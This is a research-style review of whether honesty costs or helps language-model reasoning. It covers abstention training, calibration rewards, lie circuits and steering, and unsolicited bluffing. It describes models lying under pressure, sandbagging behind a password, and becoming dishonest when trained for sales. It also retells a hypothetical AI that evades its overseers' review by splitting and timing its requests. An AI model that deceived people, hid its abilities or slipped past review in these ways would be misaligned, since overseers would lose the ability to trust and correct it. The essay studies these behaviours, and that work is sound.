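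A better experiment would give one model two traits with equally wide training, one that might help it reason and one that certainly doesn't, such as honesty and a preference for British spelling. Researchers would then train the model only on ability, using some tasks where honesty should help, such as long proofs, and others where it shouldn't. If both traits lasted equally well, wide training would be enough to explain why. If honesty outlasted the spelling preference, mainly when the model was working on proofs, its usefulness would be the better explanation.

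## Whether admitting ignorance improves a model's reasoning

Advocates of integration often cite honesty because a model that admits a gap in its proof can then fix it. If this happens often, honesty training should improve reasoning, which would be a negative alignment tax. In experiments since 2023, such training has mostly left reasoning about as good as before, and the clearest gains appear when scorers deduct points for wrong answers.

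### Three meanings of honesty

People use "honesty" for holding accurate beliefs, for reporting one's own uncertainty and for not deceiving others. Someone can meet one of these standards and fail another. A historian who confidently gives the wrong date for a battle has a false belief, but she has no doubts to report and isn't deceiving anyone. A good poker player estimates the odds accurately so that he can deceive his opponents by bluffing.

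*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) uses "truthfulness" for stating what is objectively true and "honesty" for stating what one believes. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes two reasons for a model to report uncertainty. The model may lack the knowledge to answer a question, or the question may be unanswerable from the information given.

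Accurate beliefs are largely a matter of ability, so a model that lost them would perform worse. Whether deceiving others would also make it perform worse is a separate question. Reporting uncertainty is harder to classify, because it could be part of good reasoning or just a rule about what to say once the reasoning is done.

A model can express doubt in its reasoning and still give an answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The models almost never abstained on grade-school mathematics. They never abstained on 1,273 medical questions, though they got between 6 and 36 percent wrong. Several abstained noticeably more as the penalty grew, but only on graduate-level science. DeepSeek-V3 once wrote in its reasoning that the safest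 reply was "I don't know", and then gave a wrong number.

### Extra effort and lucky guesses

A model that acts on its uncertainty could reason better by abandoning a derivation that doesn't follow, checking uncertain steps, or spending more time on hard problems and less on easy ones.

Mohamadi and colleagues found some evidence that admitting ignorance helps identify which problems need more attempts. They trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model earned a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". It solved 77.5 percent of new puzzles on the first attempt. When they asked again each time it said "I don't know", up to a total of 64 attempts, it solved 92.5 percent. A copy trained without the penalty always answered, and taking a majority vote among its attempts raised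 its score only from 85 to 88 percent.

On competition mathematics, the advantage was fewer attempts. Another model trained with the penalty reached 90.3 percent with an average of 1.43 attempts per problem. Its counterpart, which always answered, reached 91.1 percent but needed sixteen attempts at every problem. In both experiments, though, software outside the model used its admissions of ignorance to decide when to spend computation on another attempt. The admissions didn't make any single attempt better.

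A model that abstains also gives up its lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test and can only guess at the other 40, and a quarter of its guesses are right. It would answer 70 questions correctly if it guessed and 60 if it abstained.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
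| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Alignment tax | | | | +10 | −20 |

Honesty costs 10 points under one scoring rule and gains 20 under the other, although the two models know the same things and reason equally well. More generally, if an error costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Answering beats abstaining only when:

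*p > k / (1 + k)*

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining earns zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. If its guesses are right a quarter of the time, guessing and abstaining earn the same score on average when a wrong answer loses a third of a point.

The result of the removal test would also depend on the scoring rule. If researchers removed the second model's honesty and it began to guess, its score would fall from 60 to 40 under the stricter rule. This would make honesty seem necessary for the model's performance, but the drop doesn't count as evidence because a test that deducts points for errors already requires honesty. Under the lenient rule, removing honesty would raise the score by 10 points.

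The reversal also happens with real models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with different penalties, then scored each copy under several rules. The scores are out of 100:

| Points lost per error on the test | Trained with no penalty | Trained with a penalty of 1 | Trained with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 64.0 |
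| 1 | 78.1 | 81.8 | 61.5 |
| 10 | −20.2 | 23.3 | 39.2 |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, the alignment tax on the mildly cautious model is only 0.7 points. Guesses are rarely right in mathematics without answer options, so the model had few correct guesses to lose. Over repeated attempts, it lost about one right answer for every six wrong ones it avoided. The most cautious model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided.

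### Problems with no answer

Liu and colleagues wanted to test honesty without testing what a model remembers. They wrote problems that contain everything needed for the answer, then made half of them unanswerable. For example, if soup costs $4, a sandwich costs $3 more than soup and a pie costs twice as much as a sandwich, then a pie costs $14. Without the statement about the sandwich, the correct answer is "Unknown". The actual problems involved 15 prices, chains of 5 to 14 steps and some irrelevant statements.

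Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO failed completely. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The three models could hardly ever solve the answerable problems, but "Unknown" was right half the time, so they all learned to say it every time.

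The researchers' own method, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to each group of attempts, as though the model had written it. The group then always contains a success to learn from. These are the results for two of the models, in percent correct:

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, answerable | Qwen2.5 3B, unanswerable | Qwen3 1.7B, answerable | Qwen3 1.7B, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
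| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 7.7 | 99.7 | 33.3 | 99.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, easier problems first | 99.0 | 89.2 | 94.9 | 99.3 |
| ANCHOR | 39.4 | 91.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

With ANCHOR, Qwen3 1.7B became almost perfect at both solving problems and recognizing unanswerable ones. The worked solutions it trained on are enough to explain why it got better at solving problems, so the result doesn't show that honesty helped. To test that, researchers could train two copies of the model on the same answerable problems and solutions, and add unanswerable problems for only one copy. They would then compare the copies on answerable problems alone. Liu and colleagues didn't include such a comparison.

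It is also unclear how much of this is honesty. A model has to follow the chains of statements to establish that none of them leads to the price of a pie, and it solves the answerable problems the same way. In a second set of problems, the models had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of rules. "No" is the right answer to half of these, but it is a judgment about logic rather than an admission of ignorance.

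A high rate of abstention proves little. The models that always said "Unknown" were right about every unanswerable problem but had learned nothing about prices. *KARL* (2026) describes a milder version of this failure with factual questions, an "abstention trap" early in training. When all of a model's attempts at a question are either wrong or abstentions, the reward favors abstaining, which can stop the model from becoming more accurate.

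### Training models to say they don't know

In an early measurement of the tax on honesty, Yang and colleagues asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times to find which it could answer. Then they trained copies of it to answer those and admit ignorance on the rest. One copy learned to give a plain apology for the questions the original model never got right. Another also learned to state its confidence in words. A third learned from all ten attempts, with each wrong answer replaced by an apology. As a control, they trained a copy on the correct answers to all the questions.

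| | Accuracy (%) | Ignorance admitted when it couldn't answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.7 | 0 |
| Control, trained on correct answers | 71.5 | 0 |
| Plain apology | 71.3 | 47.7 |
| Confidence in words | 73.3 | 58.9 |
| All ten attempts | 68.9 | 67.7 |

The tax ranges from 0.4 to 4.8 points, but the control lost 2.2 points without becoming more honest, so part of the loss probably comes from the extra training. The accuracy figures also count a hedged reply as correct if it contains the right answer, so a model could express doubt without losing credit. Yang and colleagues called the tax low because ratings of the models' helpfulness hardly changed, from 8.62 out of 10 to 8.61 and 8.56 for the two copies they tested. Those ratings covered tasks like summarizing and creative writing, so they are weak evidence about reasoning.

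Later researchers used reinforcement learning. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. Another copy got −1 for anything except a right answer. On four tests of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B averaged as follows when it couldn't look anything up:

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 |
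| Rewarded only for right answers | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Admitting ignorance scores 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 |

The honest copy scores 5.7 points lower than the copy rewarded only for right answers, and this difference is its alignment tax. If each error loses a point, the honest copy scores 37.1 points higher.

Wei and colleagues also tested the model on grade-school mathematics, which was not part of the training. Accuracy rose from 83.0 percent before training to 84.6 percent afterwards. A gain of 1.6 points on about 1,300 problems could easily be chance. Even a real gain might have come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison leaves out the copy rewarded only for right answers.

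An older method, which trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it can't answer, did far worse. The model declined 91.3 percent of the mathematics problems and solved only 2.4 percent. A model that imitated correct answers and never abstained still solved just 16.3 percent, so this kind of imitation apparently hurt performance at mathematics whether or not it taught the model to admit ignorance.

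Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest check on other abilities in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They rewarded two Qwen3 models for any response that didn't contradict documents from the web, so "I don't know" received the same reward as a correct answer. After training, the larger model abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent.

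Across ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, code and following instructions, the larger model's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 and the smaller model's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. On one set of hard reasoning tasks, the larger model gained 4 points and the smaller one lost 2.4. If admitting ignorance made models reason better, we would expect both to improve. The averages may be slightly inflated, because Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever any of these scores fell by more than 10 percent.

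### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can report uncertainty without giving up its guesses, by answering every question and saying how likely it is to be right. Ordinary post-training tends to make models overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to prevent this by adding a term to the usual reward. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, then:

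*reward = c − (q − c)²*

A model with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.20 on average if it states 100 percent confidence, but 0.36 if it states 60 percent. In general, a model that states its true probability *p* scores *p*² on average. It can raise that average only by finding an answer that is more likely to be right, so choosing a bad answer just because it is easy to be confident about doesn't help.

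Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With this reward, its accuracy was 62.1 percent and its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 63.0 percent and 0.37 with the ordinary reward. The calibrated model was more accurate on six other tests, at 56.2 percent against 53.9. That gain didn't recur when they trained on mathematics instead. The calibrated model was then about equal on mathematics and less accurate on other subjects, at 50.9 percent against 52.5.

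Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and calibration compete. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the gradients for the two goals conflict, and they kept accuracy level with ordinary training by separating the goals. Such a conflict is compatible with the reward's mathematics, which describes the best possible model, not how training gets there. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that giving calibration more weight traded accuracy for calibration and did not consistently improve both. But *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that was at least as accurate as ordinary training on two mathematics models.

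These methods mostly aim to avoid losing accuracy, and several succeed. That is useful to developers who want calibrated models, but a model whose accuracy stays the same has not become a better reasoner.

### Taking the habit away

A gain in reasoning from honesty training can persist after the honesty is gone, so supporting the proposal would require showing that a model reasons worse when researchers remove its habit of admitting ignorance. The tasks used to measure this would have to be ones that don't test honesty. None of these experiments shows such a decline. TruthfulQA scores fell after researchers edited out refusal, but that doesn't count as evidence because TruthfulQA itself tests truthfulness.

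Chen and colleagues came close by telling their honest model to make its best guess, which suspended the habit at least for that prompt. When allowed to abstain, the larger model correctly answered 18.0 percent of the PopQA questions and 44.2 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions. When it had to guess, it scored 20.6 and 48.8 percent, almost exactly what the original model scored under the same instruction. Learning to abstain had apparently not reduced the model's knowledge, and the model didn't need to abstain to use it.

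Damani and colleagues instead told their model to leave out the analysis of its own uncertainty that it normally wrote. Accuracy fell from 62.1 to 61.7 percent on the kind of question it had trained on, and rose from 56.2 to 56.5 percent on the other tests. The model's stated confidence became less accurate but remained much more accurate than the ordinary model's. This is weak evidence about whether doubt helps reasoning, because the model wrote the analysis after its answer and could no longer change it. A fairer test would let the model revise its answer after examining its doubts.

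A better test would be to suppress a model's internal signal of doubt while it works through long problems that all have answers. Researchers would require an answer every time, so that lucky guesses and abstentions couldn't affect the comparison, and suppress an unrelated signal of equal strength as a control. If the model then made more mistakes, especially in long derivations, its reasoning would depend on keeping track of what it doesn't know. But a model that lies competently also keeps track of what it doesn't know, and it's hard to see why losing only the willingness to report doubt would make its proofs worse.

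## Whether lying costs a model performance

A model could lose the third kind of honesty, which is not deceiving others, and still know everything it knew before. According to one argument, it would still perform worse, because lying takes extra work and spreads errors. According to an opposing argument, it wouldn't, because lying is often useful and a rule against it limits what a capable planner can do.

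### The argument that lies are expensive

Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) observes that facts are connected, so one lie can require others. A man who falsely claims to have been on a business trip may have to invent a secret client when a friend asks about it, and then an excuse when the friend offers to call his boss. *Dark Side Epistemology*, also by Yudkowsky, argues that people who defend a false claim long enough end up misdescribing the general laws that contradict it, and finally the rules of reasoning. Someone who denies that humans evolved has to misdescribe evolution, and then what scientists mean by a theory.

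Applied to a model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A liar has to work out the truth and also a false story that fits what the listener knows.
2. Each false statement needs others to support it, and protecting them eventually distorts the liar's own reasoning.
3. So a model that deceives people will perform worse than an honest one.

The second premise treats lying to others and lying to oneself alike. A con artist who privately keeps the facts straight has not damaged his reasoning the way a creationist who believes his own defenses has. Yudkowsky also concedes that many lies never spin out of control, and commenters on the essay added that people rarely check and that liars improve with practice. For example, Yudkowsky suggested that a geologist might catch someone passing off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble, but a geologist replied that most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

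A liar who gets caught loses other people's trust but keeps skills such as algebra. *Entangled Truths* recommends silence as well as honesty, so a model could also avoid the risks of lying by declining to answer.

The first premise is easier to test. People take longer to answer when they lie. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in three reasoning models. They told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", who answers without caring what is true, and gave it 210 multiple-choice questions. All three models wrote the least reasoning when playing the truth-teller.

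Lying therefore took extra computation, the unit in which Jan Leike prefers to measure the alignment tax. But Morales and colleagues had predicted that the bullshitter would write less than the truth-teller, because someone indifferent to the truth has no need to work it out. It wrote more, so some of the extra reasoning may have come from working out how to play an odd role. The liar also had to choose among three false options, while the truth-teller had only one true option. The experiment measured the work of producing a lie, not whether a model that lies in one conversation does worse at mathematics in the next.

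### The argument that lies are useful

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that developers can't simply train deception out of a capable AI. If deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and intelligence largely consists of noticing and exploiting useful facts.

Soares illustrates this with an invented AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Long instructions cause delays because people stop to review them. Training has taught the AI to drop any thought of avoiding review, so it never considers the problem in those terms. But it has a general technique that worked on other problems, which is to translate a difficulty into an abstract graph and search for a route through it. The search finds one: send a dozen small requests first, then wait for a particular weekday to send the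 long one. The AI has now evaded its overseers without having any thought that its training would have blocked. Soares calls the details of the story unlikely and defends only the general pattern:

1. Deceiving people would sometimes help an AI reach its goals.
2. A capable AI has general techniques for finding whatever helps.
3. Developers can't reliably stop those techniques from finding deception without weakening the techniques.
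4. So reliable honesty costs ability.

On this account, training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts reduces its performance only a little, but the training stops working as the AI becomes more capable. Training it not to combine its techniques in new ways would severely reduce its performance.

MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, also by Soares, reaches a similar conclusion from Yudkowsky's premise that truths are connected. If developers tried to hide from an AI that the Earth is round, it could still work this out from the shadows in two Egyptian cities, as Eratosthenes did, unless they also deprived it of trigonometry. The connections between facts that make lies hard to maintain also make it hard to hide the advantages of lying from an AI without depriving it of other knowledge.

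The argument fails if its first premise is false, and Soares accepts that developers could in principle make it false. If deception didn't serve an AI's goals, the AI could freely consider deceiving its operators, conclude that it shouldn't, and lose no ability. Soares thinks building such an AI would require solving the hardest part of alignment. Even this AI's abilities wouldn't depend on its honesty, though. Its honesty would follow from its goals and planning, just as the deceptive planner's deception did, but its goals would be better.

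### Reasoning made models more honest

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning affects a model's willingness to recommend deception. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote dilemmas in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. They also added rising costs to an existing set of everyday dilemmas, including one in which a video game player finds a bug that would guarantee victory in a match with prize money.

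The experiment used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. The open models had to choose between the two options either immediately or after deliberating, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length.

The models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time when they answered immediately, and less often as the downside of honesty grew. Reasoning first made them significantly more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally made them more likely still. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Since the models chose deception in only about a fifth of their immediate answers, reasoning could have changed at most that share from deceptive to honest.

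Arguments for honesty may not explain the whole effect. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning of the largest Gemma, cut off before the decision, and asked it to predict the choice. It was right about 97 percent of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty, but only 53 percent of the time when Gemma recommended deception. The reasoning revealed more than their comparison of the second figure to chance suggests, because the predictor expected deception in only about 3 percent of the honest cases. Still, it missed nearly half of the deceptive recommendations after reading almost a thousand words of deliberation.

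Their preferred explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable. They made small changes of three kinds and counted how often the models switched their answers:

- **Paraphrase:** they reworded the dilemma or reversed the order of the options.
- **Resampling:** they had the model reason about the same dilemma again, for a total of five attempts.
- **Noise:** they added small random numbers to the model's internal state as it wrote.

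Each time, deceptive answers became honest much more often than honest ones became deceptive. On this view, reasoning moves a model among possible answers until it settles in the honest region, which is larger and more stable.

Deception could look fragile partly because it is less common than honesty. Suppose a model picks the honest option at random 80 percent of the time, whatever the dilemma. If researchers ask it again, 80 percent of its deceptive answers will become honest, while only 20 percent of its honest answers will become deceptive. Gemma was more than 90 percent confident in the choices whose reasoning the researchers examined, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because it might have been equally confident of the opposite choice after writing different reasoning.

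Another test avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of internal states that led to the same answer and moved gradually from one to the other. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, all 192 paths between honest states preserved the honest answer, but 31 of the 192 paths between deceptive states lost the deceptive answer. In the smaller Qwen, every honest and deceptive path preserved the answer. Adding strong noise reduced the number of Qwen paths that did so to 172 honest and 164 deceptive, a difference that could easily be chance.

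This is encouraging evidence about reliability, since it suggests that small disturbances usually push these models toward honesty. But it doesn't show that the models' reasoning depends on honesty, because the researchers varied how much the models reasoned and measured honesty, not the reverse.

The models were also recommending what someone else should do, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the models might not do the same themselves under pressure. Reasoning does not strengthen every commitment, either. In experiments by Latif and colleagues, turning it on made two Qwen3 models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests.

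### What changes inside a model that lies

An experiment in the other direction would make a model less honest and then test its abilities. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B. They first looked for the parts of the model that produce a lie. When they told it to lie about the capital of Australia, false answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared in its middle layers while it was still processing the formatting markers between the question and the answer. Disabling parts of the early and middle layers at those markers often made the model tell the truth instead. The model didn't use the markers this way when it answered truthfully.

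Lying therefore seems to take additional steps, as the first argument predicts, but those steps use only a small part of the model. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, reduced its lies to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. This complicates a removal test, because if the model answers truthfully when those few heads are off, its honesty may have no separate mechanism for researchers to remove.

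Huan and colleagues also found a direction in the model's internal state that runs between lying and honesty. Pushing the state toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent even when the prompt told the model to lie, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to zero. They then measured general knowledge on MMLU:

| Push | Strength | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toward lying | 0.5 | 57.1 |
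| None | 0 | 61.3 |
| Toward honesty | 0.5 | 59.4 |
| Toward honesty | 1.0 | 59.7 |

Pushing the model toward honesty carried an alignment tax of 1.6 to 1.9 points. Pushing it toward lying lowered performance by 4.2 points, 2.3 more than an equal push toward honesty. If the drop from the equal honesty push reflects the damage any such change does, the remaining 2.3 points seem to come from removing honesty.

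But a model that has become more inclined to lie may give false answers on the test even if it knows as much as before. The pattern of errors would help distinguish lying from lost knowledge. A model that had lost knowledge should mostly miss questions it could barely answer before, while a lying model would also miss easy ones. Pushing the model in an unrelated direction would also be a useful control.

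Dishonesty clearly helped the model sell. The researchers had it play a salesperson in three-round conversations with a simulated buyer, and scored its honesty and its sales. Pushing the model toward honesty lowered its sales, but it still sold more than equally honest versions made by prompting alone. Some of the sales lost through prompting could therefore have been kept at the same level of honesty.

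### Better reasoners bluffed more when it paid

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) gave 18 models a chance to deceive without suggesting that they do so. The models played matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose A or B, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The model chose first and sent the other player a message before that player chose. A model that had picked A could write that it had picked B. Each model played every version of the game 144 times.

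All the models misrepresented their choices in at least one version. Eleven did so significantly more often in matching pennies than in a version where nobody could earn any points. Eleven also did so more often when the message arrived before the other player's choice than when it arrived too late to affect it. The highest rate in matching pennies was about 50 percent, the rate we would expect of an ideal player, because a message that is false half the time gives the other player no information.

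Taylor and Bergen also compared each model's scores on two reasoning tests with how much more it misrepresented its choice when doing so could benefit it. Four of the six correlations were significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. Models trained to reason also bluffed substantially more than ordinary models from the same families. If reasoning depended on honesty toward others, we would expect the best reasoners to be unusually honest, but in this game they weren't.

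The evidence is only correlational, as the researchers say, and 17 models is a small sample. Reasoning models usually get more training of every kind, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. Bluffing in a competitive game is also a mild form of dishonesty, and a poker player who bluffs may be honest with friends.

Training experiments give more direct evidence that pursuing a goal can make a model less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone and Belle, 2026), models trained to earn as much as possible when bargaining got better deals and became more dishonest. The effect may be small, though. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model lied 21 percent of the time before further training, 23 to 25 percent after training aimed at business results, and 17 to 18 percent after training aimed at honesty.

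### Why reasoning seems to have opposite effects

Reasoning was associated with more honesty in the dilemmas but less in the game. Differences between model generations can't fully explain this contrast, because both studies tested the Gemma 3 family and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Taylor and Bergen also included older models such as GPT-3.5.

The tasks differ more. A question about taking credit for a teammate's work prompts a model to think about fairness, while a list of points for each combination of choices prompts it to think about winning. Reasoning may make a model respond more strongly to whatever the situation seems to call for. The game provides some evidence for this explanation, since adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misrepresentation in eight models, including two of the four reasoning models that Taylor and Bergen identify,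 besides GPT-OSS 120B. A better test would be to give the same model both tasks, with and without reasoning.

The studies also made different comparisons. Yuan and colleagues compared the same model with and without deliberation, so they could attribute the change to deliberation. Taylor and Bergen compared models whose training differed in many ways.

Longer deliberation made the models in the dilemmas more honest, but the reasoning models in the game wrote more before misrepresenting a choice, as did the models that Morales and colleagues told to lie. These results are compatible because the researchers controlled the length of the reasoning only in the dilemmas, where they could observe its effect on honesty. In the other two experiments, the models wrote as much as they liked, and planning a lie may have made them write more. Similarly, extra time may help a student solve a problem, even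 though students often spend the longest on problems they get wrong.

### What honesty training changed

If honesty toward others supports other abilities, making a dishonest model honest should improve those abilities. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tried to make Claude models honest in five situations where the models said things they seemed to know were false. In some of these, the researchers had trained the models to lie. In others, an ordinary Claude model lied under pressure, for example while playing a campaign worker who has to defend a candidate.

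The most effective training used honest responses to prompts that encouraged deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65 percent. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had less effect, so the improvement didn't come just from the models forgetting how to lie as they were trained further.

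In one of the five situations, honesty training improved a model's mathematics performance only by making it stop hiding an ability it already had. The researchers had trained the model to solve mathematics problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The best combination of honesty training and prompting recovered 58 percent of the unlocked model's performance without the password. On a benchmark, this would count as a negative alignment tax, and removing the honesty might well lower the score again, so the result could easily be mistaken for evidence that honesty improves mathematical ability. Adding random noise to the model's internal state also worked very well, even though noise does not train a model to value the truth.

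The study also provides evidence that training a model to lie about a subject doesn't corrupt its judgment of that subject elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues showed the dishonest models their own statements in a separate conversation and asked whether they were false, the models distinguished lies from truths fairly well. Given one of each, they would have rated the lie as more likely to be false about 82 percent of the time. The training also hadn't taught the models to keep up the lie, so they avoided much of the work that makes lying hard for people. A model that had to maintain one consistent story for months might lose more performance.

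The researchers mention that a technique for making models honest might reduce their abilities or make them refuse harmless role-play, but they measured honesty and lie detection, not general ability. One result shows a conflict between honesty and preventing harm. In another of the five situations, the setup prevented Claude from refusing, and it gave wrong answers to users who revealed a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbor's Wi-Fi password. The best method made it answer honestly in around 80 percent or more of these cases, so it gave those users correct information. The researchers take no position on whether a model should lie when it can't refuse.

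### Tasks that might depend on honesty toward others

A model working alone on a proof or a program has nobody to deceive. Lying on the test or damage from the intervention could explain any loss of ability on such tasks in these experiments. So a model probably doesn't need to be honest with others to work well alone, although nobody has removed that honesty precisely enough to be sure.

In one-off competitive tasks, such as selling to a stranger or playing matching pennies, honesty can reduce performance. The alignment tax in these tasks is the performance a model loses by acting on that value, like the income the honest roofer gives up.

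Honesty is most likely to help in repeated dealings with people or other AI systems that remember who lied to them. The roofer may lose a sale this year but gain three referrals next year. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes creating this incentive through reputation penalties for AI agents that trade in online marketplaces. If the penalty were large enough, an agent that lost its honesty would lose income. Honesty would then be useful in that marketplace, but this wouldn't show that the agent's thinking depended on honesty, since a deceptive planner that understood the penalties would behave honestly there too.
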